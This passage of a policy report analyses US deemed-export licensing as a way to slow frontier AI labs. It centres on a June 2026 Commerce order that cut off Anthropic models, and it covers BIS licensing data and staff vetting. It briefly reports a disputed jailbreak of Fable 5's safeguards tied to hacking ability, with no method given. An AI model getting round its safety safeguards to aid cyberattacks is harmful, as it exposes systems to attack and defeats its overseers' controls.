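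Political pressure on the exclusion comes mostly from concern about China. According to Mayer Brown, the belief that open university research is a strategic advantage is weakening in Washington. A bill introduced in both houses of Congress in September 2025 would deny universities federal money for fundamental research with certain foreign institutions, including Chinese universities that do defence research. Another proposal, which Congress left out of the annual defence act, would have made universities track some researchers on Pentagon-funded projects after they left and report any later work for certain foreign organisations.

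Neither proposal, as Mayer Brown describes them, would change the test in section 734.8, but the government could narrow the exclusion in practice through grant terms. Mayer Brown expects more awards to require security plans, disclosures about staff and continued monitoring. Those requirements don't by themselves stop anyone from publishing. If an agency also demanded the right to block a paper, or barred foreign nationals from the project, the work would stay subject to the EAR until the researchers had satisfied those terms and were free to publish.

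## What happened when the government cut off Anthropic's foreign staff in June 2026?

The exclusion for published technology gave Anthropic little protection in June 2026, because the company sells access to its best models and keeps their weights secret. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person, including its own employees, could access Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The requirement covered its foreign staff for two weeks for Mythos 5 and eighteen days for Fable 5. This is the closest the government has come to testing deemed-export licensing as a way to slow a frontier lab. It was a poor test, though, because officials wanted to take a product off the market, and nobody has shown that Anthropic's research slowed.

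### A plan that stayed out of the executive order

Before the letter, Trump administration officials had suggested barring foreign employees of US labs from using frontier models. The industry objected, and the idea did not appear in the executive order on AI that President Trump issued on 2 June. The Information reported this after the letter, in *Anthropic Ban Stirs Concerns at OpenAI and Beyond*. Just Security repeats the account without naming an official or quoting a draft, so it is unclear whether officials had a detailed proposal or had done little more than discuss the idea.

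OpenAI had opposed such restrictions. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told staff in a Slack message that the company had argued forcefully to the government that leadership in AI depends on hiring the best people from anywhere in the world. The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026), which summarises The Information's report, adds that Kwon found the situation hard to interpret and was still trying to work out what it meant for other labs.

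The executive order seemed to settle the matter in the companies' favour. It told agencies to set up a voluntary scheme in which developers could show the government a new model up to thirty days before release. Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* quotes the order as creating no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models.

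But the executive order created no new licence requirement and left BIS's existing powers unchanged. Ten days later Commerce used those powers to impose on one company, for two models, roughly what the industry thought it had prevented. Companies had been able to lobby over the executive order while officials were drafting it, but they had no such chance with Commerce's private letter.

### The letter of 12 June

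Anthropic had announced in April that Mythos was too dangerous to release publicly because it could find and exploit software flaws. On 9 June it launched Fable 5, a version with safeguards meant to block that kind of work. Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was sent the letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the company had about ninety minutes to comply.

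Bloomberg obtained a copy of the letter, and News Times carried Bloomberg's report as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Until further notice, Anthropic had to apply for an "individually-validated license" before exporting, reexporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick expressly included deemed exports and deemed reexports. The requirement therefore applied to a Canadian on a work visa in San Francisco and to a British citizen in London. According to DW, the *New York Times* called the order "unusually expansive" because it could stop Anthropic's employees in allied countries from using the models.

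An application for a deemed-export licence covers one person, so Anthropic would presumably have had to file one for each foreign employee who needed either model. Each employee would have had no lawful access until BIS approved their application. The licence requirement alone kept the staff out from the first evening, without the government having to deny or delay any application.

Lutnick cited two legal authorities. The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technologies. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Dawn, reports that an export control expert said Commerce had never used this power before. The second, 15 CFR 744.22(b), covers diversion to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick wrote that the models posed this risk, but he did not describe the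 evidence or say what a foreign intelligence service might do with the models.

Four members of the House, two from each party, asked about both grounds within a week. In a letter published by the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026), they requested the factual basis for the military-intelligence finding and the test results behind it. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that section 4817 requires before the government identifies an emerging technology and, if not, what authority allowed Commerce to skip it.

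Commerce had often sent is-informed letters telling makers of chips and chipmaking equipment that they needed licences to supply particular Chinese customers who might be involved in weapons programmes. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that such letters often came before a broader public rule. The letter to Anthropic was much broader than these earlier letters, restricting dealings with every foreign person in the world over models that had faced no export restrictions the day before.

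### Why everyone lost access

Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everybody that evening. Its other models stayed available, including Claude Opus 4.8, which Fortune (2026) described as less powerful than the two withdrawn models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to the recall of a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" but said the company would obey.

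The worldwide shutdown happened because the order covered customers as well as employees. A company can establish which of its employees are foreign persons far more easily than it can check millions of customers. If Lutnick had restricted only the employees, Anthropic could have locked out its foreign staff and kept selling both models. Such an order would have attracted much less attention, and customers would have had little reason to complain.

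The episode is a poor guide to how long a staff-only order would last, because Anthropic's best products were also offline. The company, last valued at more than $900 billion, had filed confidentially to go public. More than eighty cybersecurity executives and experts, some of them from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, and foreign governments also complained. If only the staff had been locked out, the government would have faced less of this pressure and could probably have kept the order in place for longer.

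### Two accounts of the cause

Both sides agreed that someone had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak"), but disagreed about how much it mattered and how Anthropic had responded.

David Sacks, the White House's former lead AI adviser, gave the government's account. He said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Press reports identified the partner as Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the administration turned to export controls as a last resort. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), a legal analysis, presents both this account and the company's.

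Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The company had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without any jailbreak. In the weeks before the launch, it had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private firms, and no tester had found a universal jailbreak. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release.

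In its statement, Anthropic did not mention any earlier request to fix or withdraw the model, the part of Sacks's account that most needs an answer. The government published no technical evidence with the order. If the jailbreak did no more than Anthropic described, withdrawing two models worldwide was a strange response, particularly as the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities.

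Some observers suspected that the June order was politically motivated. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had blacklisted it as a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out, but his remark is weak evidence about why the Commerce Department acted.

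Neither side's account concerns Anthropic's foreign employees. A Bloomberg analysis in Insurance Journal did report growing concern in Washington about insiders and the theft of model weights, and Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, had asked officials that month how the government could protect weights from China. But it is doubtful that this concern led to the order, since Anthropic's foreign staff were among the first people whose access Lutnick restored in his next letter. They probably lost access because "foreign person" covers both employees and customers, and the letter of 12 June made no exception for employees.

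### How the controls ended

Talks began at once. Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day, and on 15 June they went to the Commerce Department, where National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross joined them. Lutnick held regular calls with the company.

In a second letter, on 26 June, Lutnick said that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. The annex listed more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were now in place and that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on standards and releases. The letter gave no details of that commitment, and it was unclear how Anthropic had dealt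 with the jailbreak, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*.

The second letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. For four days, a foreign engineer at Anthropic could lawfully use Mythos 5, the stronger model, while the company still needed a licence to show her Fable 5, the version with safeguards against hacking. This makes more sense if officials were worried about public use of Fable 5, the consumer product that someone had jailbroken, than if they were worried about what foreign staff might learn.

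Lutnick reserved the right to change the scope of the requirement if circumstances changed, and to alter the list of approved organisations at any time. On 30 June he wrote on X that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, and said that deemed exports no longer needed a licence either. The *New York Times* saw a letter to the company to the same effect, according to GigaLaw's *Commerce Department Lifts Restrictions on Anthropic's AI Models*.

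In both cases Anthropic's staff regained access because Lutnick changed the requirement for all of them at once, so the episode is no evidence of how BIS would have handled many individual applications or how long it would have taken. A government that wanted to slow a lab would have to delay those applications. The administration showed no wish to do that in June, and its spokesman boasted that it had worked through the problem "in just two weeks".

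### Is using a model a release?

The June letter required a licence even for people who only typed questions into the models. Lawyers doubted that Commerce could do this, because a customer who sends a prompt and gets a reply doesn't see the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's essay on the order concludes that if this exchange isn't a release, Commerce had no authority to restrict foreign nationals' access inside the United States.

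BIS's past advice supports the doubters. In three advisory opinions, issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that letting someone use software over the internet is not an export as long as no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied widely on these opinions and that they were still on BIS's website when Lutnick's letter went out. BIS can change its position, but here it had apparently done so in a confidential letter to one company.

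The House also seems to have thought that BIS lacked this power. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend ECRA to let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. The bill was still pending at the end of June. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein treat it as a sign that existing law doesn't cover remote use. But legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove a doubt, and the House's view in 2026 doesn't settle the meaning of a law Congress enacted in 2018.

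Commerce's best reply would probably be to point to distillation. Someone who sends a model an enormous number of questions can train another model on the answers, and that model picks up many of the first one's abilities. If remote users can copy a model this way, giving them access might amount to giving them the model. Anthropic would have trouble dismissing the danger, because it has often warned that Chinese labs such as DeepSeek have done this to its models.

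The Harvard essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. A determined engineer can sometimes work backwards from object code to something like the source code, yet the deemed-export rule doesn't cover object code. By the same reasoning, a chat with a model isn't a release merely because someone could in principle distil the model. BIS's 2016 statement that "theoretical or potential access" is not a release also supports this reasoning. Distillation also takes a vast number of queries, so the distillation argument applies much better to mass copying than to an employee who asks the model to check her code.

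Another theory is that some of the model's answers could themselves count as controlled technology, which the user receives. Rozenshtein thinks this arguably covers material that would help a foreign power mount a cyberattack. But most answers contain no such material, so to justify a ban on all access, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous ones. That depends on the disputed facts about the jailbreak. The letter also restricted the models by name and didn't mention particular outputs.

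None of these difficulties arises for an employee who can open the weights file, because she has the model itself and doesn't need to distil it. Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls. The Harvard essay, which is sceptical about nearly everything else in the order, treats employees who use the weights directly as a separate case. Commerce would still have to deal with the argument that weights are object code, but its position is much stronger for these employees than for customers.

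The legal case for cutting off Anthropic's foreign staff was weaker for employees who used Mythos 5 only through a chat window, as a customer would, and strongest for those who worked on the inside of the models. A government that wanted to slow a lab would care most about the latter, so it would keep the most useful part of its power even if a court ruled that customers' prompts are not exports. One customer, a company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside.

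### Disruption inside the company

On the night of the order, *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) suggested that the pause in frontier development that safety advocates had long wanted "may finally have happened". Albergotti reasoned that every major lab employs many foreign nationals, so applying the same rule to all the labs would make developing frontier models unprofitable and perhaps illegal.

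He was right that the rule would hurt, but "illegal" goes too far. A lab could still have built a model without a licence by staffing the work with citizens and green-card holders. The lost profit would have come mainly from losing customers, not researchers. The order named two finished models. It did not mention training code or the next model, and foreign staff could keep working on those as long as they remained EAR99.

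There is some evidence of disruption. Nearly a week after the letter, many employees still had little idea why the government had acted, and internal discussions were full of questions about what the threat was, according to NDTV's summary of a *New York Times* report. Foreign engineers had lost access to models some of them had helped build. Senior technical staff spent much of two weeks in meetings with officials, which must have left them less time for other work.

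That is evidence of confusion and lost time, but it doesn't show that research slowed. No public account gives the number of employees who lost access, names a project that was delayed or reports that anyone resigned over it, and there is no public sign that Anthropic stopped or postponed a training run. The lack of evidence proves little, because labs rarely publish their training schedules and a delay would be hard to notice in eighteen days. But without such evidence, nobody can cite June 2026 as a case in which export licensing slowed AI development.

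The order clearly also cut off customers and Anthropic's foreign staff from both models. Losing a finished model can slow research somewhat, since researchers study such models and use them as assistants. But foreign staff could still use Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and the loss lasted less than three weeks.

The cutoff may have hindered work on the jailbreak, the problem the government wanted solved. Rozenshtein warned on 15 June that a control on weights could bar some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix it. That might explain why Lutnick exempted the company's foreign staff while the public was still waiting for Fable 5, although he does not give this reason in the reported parts of his letter. A government trying to slow the lab would not have had that reason to let them back in.

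### What Kessler told Congress

In July, members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee questioned Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who runs BIS, at a budget hearing. Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, asked him about a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House before the letter went out. Kessler would not confirm or deny the report. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, attributing the decision to the government's own assessment of the risk of spreading the models. He added that another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was responsible for such assessments.

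S&P Global (2026) reported that the letter had not gone through an interagency review, and that Kessler said it did not need one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review a company's application for an export licence, but none of them has to formally sign off on an is-informed letter.

This makes the requirement easier to impose than to satisfy. Commerce can cut off a lab's foreign staff on its own authority in an afternoon, but each application to restore someone's access goes before several departments, any of which may have questions. Commerce can spare a company that process by amending or withdrawing its letter, as it did in June. That decision is largely up to the Commerce Secretary.

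Ami Bera, another Democrat, asked how the government could make the next lab come forward under a supposedly voluntary scheme. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the route in the executive order. That is close to an open threat, and it suggests that the June letter may influence labs that never receive a similar letter.

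OpenAI may already have been an example. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, it released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners and said the government had asked it to. The executive order had already set out a process for early review and trusted partners, so the letter to Anthropic may not have been the reason. But OpenAI had just seen its main rival lose two models overnight, and it had said it did not consider such reviews sustainable.

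Kessler's threat concerned the release of models, not who may work on them. Labs have no public standard for judging whether the government will restrict their staff again. In August a group of senators asked the administration how it decides that a model is risky enough to justify limits on its development, its release or foreign nationals' access to it. Their letter (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026) gave the administration thirty days to reply.

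## What has licensing done to companies that already need it for foreign staff?

BIS denies very few applications for deemed-export licences, but it can take months to decide, and the employee has to stay away from the controlled work until it does. Anthropic's staff never went through this process in June 2026, because Lutnick restored their access all at once. Employers in other industries have long experience of it, and theirs is the best available guide to how a lab would fare. Some of them complain of lost recruits and understaffed projects, but there is no public figure for how much research they lost. Many have arranged their work so that few people need a licence.

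### From the visa form to the decision

An employer often has to consider export controls before a foreign employee arrives. To hire someone on an H-1B visa, it files Form I-129 with the immigration service, certifying that it has reviewed the EAR and the State Department's weapons rules. It also certifies either that it needs no licence to release its technology to that person, or that it needs one and will withhold the technology until the licence arrives.

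The certification mainly makes the employer work out how its technology is classified. Ticking the second box doesn't start a licence application, and immigration officials play no part in BIS's decision to grant a licence. A frontier lab whose code and methods are EAR99 can generally tick the first box. If BIS later imposed a licence requirement, the lab couldn't rely on its old certification, because the requirement would apply to each new release of technology.

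The employer submits a separate licence application to BIS for each person. According to Just Security, the employer describes the job and the technology and encloses a résumé, which officials read for signs that the person might pass the technology on.

*BIS’ Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (Scott, 2024), an audit by the Commerce Department's inspector general, describes what a licensing officer does next. The officer checks that the application is complete, that the names and addresses are genuine and that the technology has the right classification number. The officer then reviews the stated use and the recipient, who in a deemed export is the employee. BIS's enforcement staff may recommend approval or denial, other departments may review the case, and a senior officer countersigns the decision.

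BIS has nine days to do an initial review, and can then refer the application to the Defense, Energy and State departments. They have thirty days to respond. Each makes its own recommendation, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors. If they disagree, the case goes to an interagency committee and sometimes to a more senior one. BIS must decide the application or refer it to the president within ninety days of receiving it, not counting time spent waiting for the applicant to answer a question.

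Serious disagreements are uncommon. Of more than 40,000 licence applications of all kinds in fiscal year 2022, the first committee reviewed 446 and passed 33 of those up, according to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2022*. The timetable's weak point is that an application isn't automatically approved when BIS misses the deadline, so the employee keeps waiting.

BIS can approve an application, deny it or return it without action, which closes the file without a decision. It may return an application because information is missing, and the employer then has to apply again. It may also return one because the employer didn't need a licence, in which case the employee can start work.

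Approvals often carry conditions, such as keeping the person out of certain files or following a written security plan. BIS has not always checked whether companies obey them. Scott (2023) reports in *Management Alert* that GAO recommended in 2002 that the Commerce Department monitor deemed-export licence conditions, and found in 2011 that the department still had no programme for doing so. A senior BIS official later said that BIS had carried out the recommendation, but the inspector general's office did not verify this.

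### Approvals and denials

BIS decides about 1,200 deemed-export applications in a typical year. Its *Analysis of U.S. Trade with India, 2022* gives worldwide totals for five years and the outcomes for Indian nationals.

| Year | Applications, all nationalities | Indian nationals | Indian: approved | Indian: returned | Indian: denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 969 | 93 | 79 | 14 | 0 |
| 2019 | 1,308 | 85 | 66 | 19 | 0 |
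| 2020 | 1,207 | 103 | 92 | 11 | 0 |
| 2021 | 924 | 116 | 99 | 17 | 0 |
| 2022 | 1,457 | 112 | 102 | 9 | 1 |

Over the five years, BIS approved 438 (86%) of the 509 applications for Indian nationals, returned 70 and denied one.

BIS denied three of 482 applications to release controlled technology to Chinese nationals in 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2022). Those 482 applications were about 40% of the worldwide total that year, compared with 8.5% for Indians. As early as the 2002 fiscal year, deemed exports made up 40% of the 777 licences BIS approved for China.

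BIS told the inspector general's office that the users of these licences are generally universities, high-technology research institutions, biochemical firms, and the medical and computer sectors. The figures for 2018 to 2022 come almost entirely from before October 2022, when BIS excluded deemed exports from its new advanced-computing controls, which meant that many Chinese chip engineers did not need licences.

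A denial rate below 1% may understate how much licensing restricts hiring, because it leaves out the people for whom nobody applied. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that export licences are slow and expensive to get, so firms seldom apply unless they expect approval. An employer that doubts it can get a licence for a Chinese engineer may hire someone else or give her different work, and neither decision appears in BIS's statistics. The officials who decided these applications were also trying to stop technology leaking, and could have denied far more if they had wanted to hold back American companies.

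Across all export licence applications, most of them for goods, BIS approved 87.2% in the 2022 fiscal year, returned 10.8% and denied 1.9%, taking 37 days on average. Shepardson, reporting for Reuters, says BIS approved 69.9% of applications involving China that year and took about 77 days on average. These averages may include some deemed exports, but too few to affect them much, since deemed exports were under 4% of everything BIS reviewed in calendar 2022.

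That small share means BIS has never had to process many deemed-export applications. If it required licences for the leading labs' training code and the labs applied for 1,500 people, its yearly deemed-export caseload would roughly double. GAO found that the part of BIS that handles licensing had 217 funded positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024. The labs would probably face long delays even if every official involved wanted to help them.

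### The chip companies' slowdown of 2018 and 2019

The closest precedent for using delay against a high-technology industry comes from the first Trump administration. Chipmakers were exposed because export controls covered their technical data, as CSET's *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* explains. In May 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the Commerce Department had begun in 2018 to sharply slow approvals for Chinese engineers at companies including Intel, Qualcomm and GlobalFoundries. Licences that had taken weeks were taking six to eight months, and the delays affected hundreds of jobs across the industry.

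A wait of six to eight months is at least twice the ninety-day limit. BIS imposed it without changing any rule and, judging by the 2020 figures, without denying many people licences. A government could slow a lab the same way once the lab's work needed licences. It could do so without announcing a policy, and each company would learn of the change only when its own applications were delayed.

BIS processed 969 deemed-export applications in 2018 and 1,308 in 2019, which is roughly consistent with a backlog followed by a catch-up. But these totals don't separate Chinese engineers from everyone else, and they fell again in 2021, possibly for reasons unrelated to policy.

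The slowdown's effect on the companies' work is unknown. A count of jobs doesn't show how many months of engineering a company lost or whether any chip came out late. Many of the engineers were also new hires, and a team waiting for a recruit carries on with the people it has. Licensing would disrupt an AI lab much more if BIS imposed it on existing staff, as it did in the June 2026 letter, because the lab would lose people in the middle of projects.

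The companies expected such losses. After the inspector general's office criticised the October 2022 exclusion, BIS asked the public whether to keep it. Most replies supported the exclusion, according to Scott's summary. Respondents said that licensing would significantly interfere with recruitment, force companies to remove experienced employees, and disrupt short-term and long-term planning. These firms wanted to avoid licensing, so they may well have exaggerated. BIS and the reviewing departments took their forecasts seriously enough to leave the exclusion in place.

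### Longer waits in 2025 and 2026

BIS has become slower at processing licence applications in general. Its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* says that it processed about 30,500 applications of all kinds in calendar 2025, in 62 days on average. BIS called this expeditious, noting that the average was 60 days in 2024 and that the government shut down for 43 days in late 2025, but the average in 2023 was 38 days. *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg report carried by Transport Topics, cites two people familiar with the data who said that the number of licences processed fell by roughly a quarter in 2025.

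Exporters describe much longer waits. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, surveyed senior compliance staff between January and March 2026 for *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*. Of the respondents, 56% put their average review time above 180 days, and a third put it at 300 days or more. Only 22% said their reviews usually finished within the 90-day limit.

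The CSIS sample is small and skewed, with 31 usable responses, about two-thirds from the semiconductor industry and nearly all from large firms. CSIS distributed the survey through three trade associations whose members want faster licensing, and companies with bad experiences had more reason to answer. This skew explains part of the gap between the survey and BIS's average of 62 days. BIS's method may explain another part, since an average over processed applications leaves out pending ones.

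Nearly all of this concerns shipments of goods. On foreign staff, CSIS reports only that respondents complained of "particularly long delays for deemed exports", without giving a number of days. *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (Zheng, 2026) gives slightly more detail, from a July survey of 31 companies by the US-China Business Council, a trade group with an interest in looser controls. About seven companies, or roughly 35% of those that answered the question, cited delays in deemed-export licences. Respondents also described rejections they thought unjustified, trouble recruiting foreign nationals, and more difficulty staffing research and development projects.

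That last complaint is the closest thing to evidence that licensing slows research. It comes from a handful of unnamed companies, and Zheng gives no figure for it. I think it is very likely true, since projects short of engineers generally run late, but we can't use it to estimate how long the delays are.

Several of CSIS's respondents said that applications for China and a few other countries had apparently passed review and were waiting at the final stage for guidance from BIS's leadership. If that is right, a few senior people can hold up a whole class of applications by not issuing a policy. This would be useful to a government that wants to slow AI labs, because applications for their Chinese researchers could be held up in the same way.

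### Keeping most staff at work

Companies that handle controlled technology usually write a technology control plan rather than apply for a licence for every foreign employee. The plan sets out who may see the technology and how the company will keep it from everyone else. BIS looks for six things in a plan: commitment from management, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

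A chip company with one controlled design among many ordinary products can keep the design files on a separate server, hold the project's meetings in a locked area and check each person's status before giving them access. A Chinese engineer on a work visa can work on the other products, and the company applies for a licence only if it wants her on the controlled design. If BIS takes eight months to decide, the company loses her help on that project for that time, but her colleagues and most of her own work are unaffected.

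When BIS excluded deemed exports from the 2022 controls, it relied partly on companies' systems for tracking what foreign staff could see. BIS officials argued that companies have strong reasons to guard their secrets, since a leak could ruin them or lead to prosecution. But they also told the inspector general's office that BIS has no programme to assess whether the tracking systems work.

An AI lab would need a somewhat different plan. In most industries a company protects stored files, so it records who opens them. But an internal AI model can produce controlled information that isn't stored anywhere, for example when an employee tests whether the model can help design a weapon. Just Security therefore recommends that labs log what staff type into internal models and what the models return.

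Weapons information is a harder problem because some of it falls under the State Department's rules, and the department's policy is to deny licences for Chinese nationals. A lab can't always tell in advance whether a model's answer will contain information covered by those rules. Just Security proposes keeping certain employees off the tests designed to draw out such answers, including some on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, while letting them use the models for other work.

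### Graded vetting

After the June 2026 order, Just Security proposed that labs match their vetting to the damage an employee could do. Labs would check most staff's immigration status and screen them against government watch lists. People who query unreleased models, or who test models for dangerous biological or hacking abilities, would also answer questions about their foreign ties, such as regular travel to certain countries, business interests there and continuing contact with those governments' agents. The few employees able to copy the raw weights or switch off a model's safeguards would face the most rigorous checks. A lab could assess these employees using the government's criteria for security clearances, including financial vulnerability, and keep reviewing them after they were hired.

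This approach is attractive because it would give more weight to a person's conduct and contacts than to their passport, which would also help with the legal limits on screening staff by nationality. A Chinese researcher with few ties to China might pass, while a Canadian with undisclosed business interests in Shanghai might not.

California law complicates such checks. An employer that hires an outside investigator to check an employee's background must generally tell the employee the scope of the investigation, get written consent and let the employee ask for a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that this can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because they don't want to give a counterintelligence assessment to the person it covers.

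The federal government may be able to help labs vet their staff. About a week before the letter to Anthropic, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies to secure the most advanced models. Their help could include "assisting with personnel vetting". Just Security suggests that agencies could withhold the sensitive information and send the lab only a recommendation about access. That would avoid much of the California problem, but it would also give officials an informal way to keep a particular researcher out, since few labs would ignore an unfavourable recommendation. The memorandum concerns willing companies, so a lab that distrusted the arrangement could presumably decline it.

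Foreign staff who pass the vetting still need a licence, though passing may make approval more likely. BIS could also write a general licence for staff who have passed, much as it did in 2024 for existing foreign staff in quantum and chip work. But a government that wanted to slow the labs would have no reason to offer one.

How much a control plan reduces the slowdown from licensing depends on what BIS controls. Suppose a lab has 100 foreign researchers, and BIS controls only the raw weights of its best model. If six of the 100 need to handle the weights, the lab can apply for licences for those six, or give their tasks to citizens and green-card holders, and the other 94 can carry on. Even if BIS refused every licence, it would slow the lab very little. Now suppose BIS controls the unpublished training code, which 80 of the researchers use every day. The lab can't restrict access to the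 code without restricting access to most of its research, so a control plan could help it prepare the 80 applications but not reduce their number.

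## How many people at a frontier lab would need a licence?

If BIS controlled unpublished training code and methods for every country, a lab with 1,000 technical staff in the United States might need licences for 50 to 340 of them. If the control applied only to China, the range might be 15 to 200. These ranges are wide because no leading lab publishes the immigration status of its staff. The best-known statistics on foreign AI talent describe where researchers were born or studied, and many of those researchers now have green cards or US passports.

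### Foreign-born, foreign-educated, non-citizen, foreign person

The foreign persons at a lab are mostly people on student and work visas. Some staff who are foreign-born, foreign-educated or non-citizens don't need a licence. Examples are a researcher who was born in Shanghai and became a US citizen in 2015, an American with a master's degree from Oxford (whom some studies count as foreign-educated), and an Indian citizen with a green card.

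Every individual who is a foreign person is a non-citizen, and nearly all non-citizens were born abroad, so foreign persons are a smaller group than either non-citizens or people born abroad. Where someone studied is a less reliable guide to whether they are a foreign person. The Economic Innovation Group's *H-1B Workers are Critical for AI Dominance* estimates that nearly four in five new H-1B holders in AI jobs completed their education at American universities. A study that sorts researchers by university can therefore count a foreign person as American, and it can also count a US citizen who studied abroad as foreign.

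Reporters confused these groups in June 2026. Fortune wrote that the order to Anthropic covered its "non-citizen employees", and Albergotti described it as limiting access to US nationals. Under either description, green-card holders would have lost access, but the letter restricted only foreign persons, a term that excludes them.

### What the talent studies measure

The claim that 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States are foreign comes from CSET's *Voices of Innovation*. CSET listed the 100 researchers with the most AI papers between 2010 and 2021, the 100 with the most citations and the 100 with the highest h-index, a measure that combines the two. The lists overlapped, leaving 217 people. CSET searched CVs, LinkedIn profiles and other public sources, and classed 70% of the researchers as "foreign-born or foreign-educated". Fifty came from China, 14 from India, 10 from the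 United Kingdom and 9 from Taiwan.

A single degree from a foreign university was enough to put someone in this category, and CSET said explicitly that it was making no claim about anyone's immigration status. Its sample also looks very different from a frontier lab's staff. About 74% of the 217 worked mainly at universities during the period, and most were late in their careers or retired. People who have worked in the United States for decades have usually had time to get a green card, so the share of foreign persons among them is probably far below 70%.

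MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's former think tank, used a younger sample: researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. It treated the country of their undergraduate degree as their country of origin. In the first edition, MacroPolo (2020) found that scientists with foreign undergraduate degrees produced two-thirds of the top-tier papers at US institutions. Of the researchers at those institutions in 2019, 31% had earned their undergraduate degrees in the United States, 27% in China, and 11% each in India and Europe, according to *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025).

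Using data from the 2022 conference, MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) found that researchers of American and Chinese origin together made up 75% of top-tier researchers at US institutions, up from 58%. The Asia Business Daily's *AI-led US Falls Behind China in Talent Competition* gives the split as 38% Chinese and 37% American. Worldwide, the Chinese-origin share of top-tier researchers rose from 29% to 47%.

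Some later articles credit quite different numbers to MacroPolo. Just Security, for example, reports that 38% of researchers at leading conferences in 2024 had studied in China as undergraduates, and that 72% of China-educated researchers now work in the United States. Both figures appear in a "Version 3.0" of MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, which also claims that 11% of top China-educated researchers still work in China, down from 16% in 2019.

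Version 3.0 is probably not a continuation of the series. When MacroPolo closed, it announced that it would publish no new work on its website, and older pages such as *Regional Dives* still carry the notice. Version 3.0 also conflicts with the earlier figures. According to Sheehan, who co-wrote the original study, 37% of the China-educated researchers in the 2019 sample worked at Chinese institutions, more than twice the share Version 3.0 gives for that year. A worldwide Chinese share of 38% in 2024 would also be a sharp fall from 47% in 2022.

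Newer research suggests that the share of top AI researchers working in China has continued to rise. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026) found that the share working in the United States fell from 46.4% in 2022 to 34.2% in 2025, while the share in China rose from 27.1% to 40.6%, according to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. Version 3.0's figure of 59% for the American share is from 2019.

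The sound editions of the tracker suggest that about two-thirds of top researchers at US institutions started their careers abroad, and that China is the largest foreign source, but even these editions can't show how many people need a licence. In 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, named 11 recruits to the company's Superintelligence Lab. All were immigrants and seven were born in China, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025). Some of them may have been US citizens for years, in which case they wouldn't need a licence.

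### Visa filings and Anthropic's prospectus

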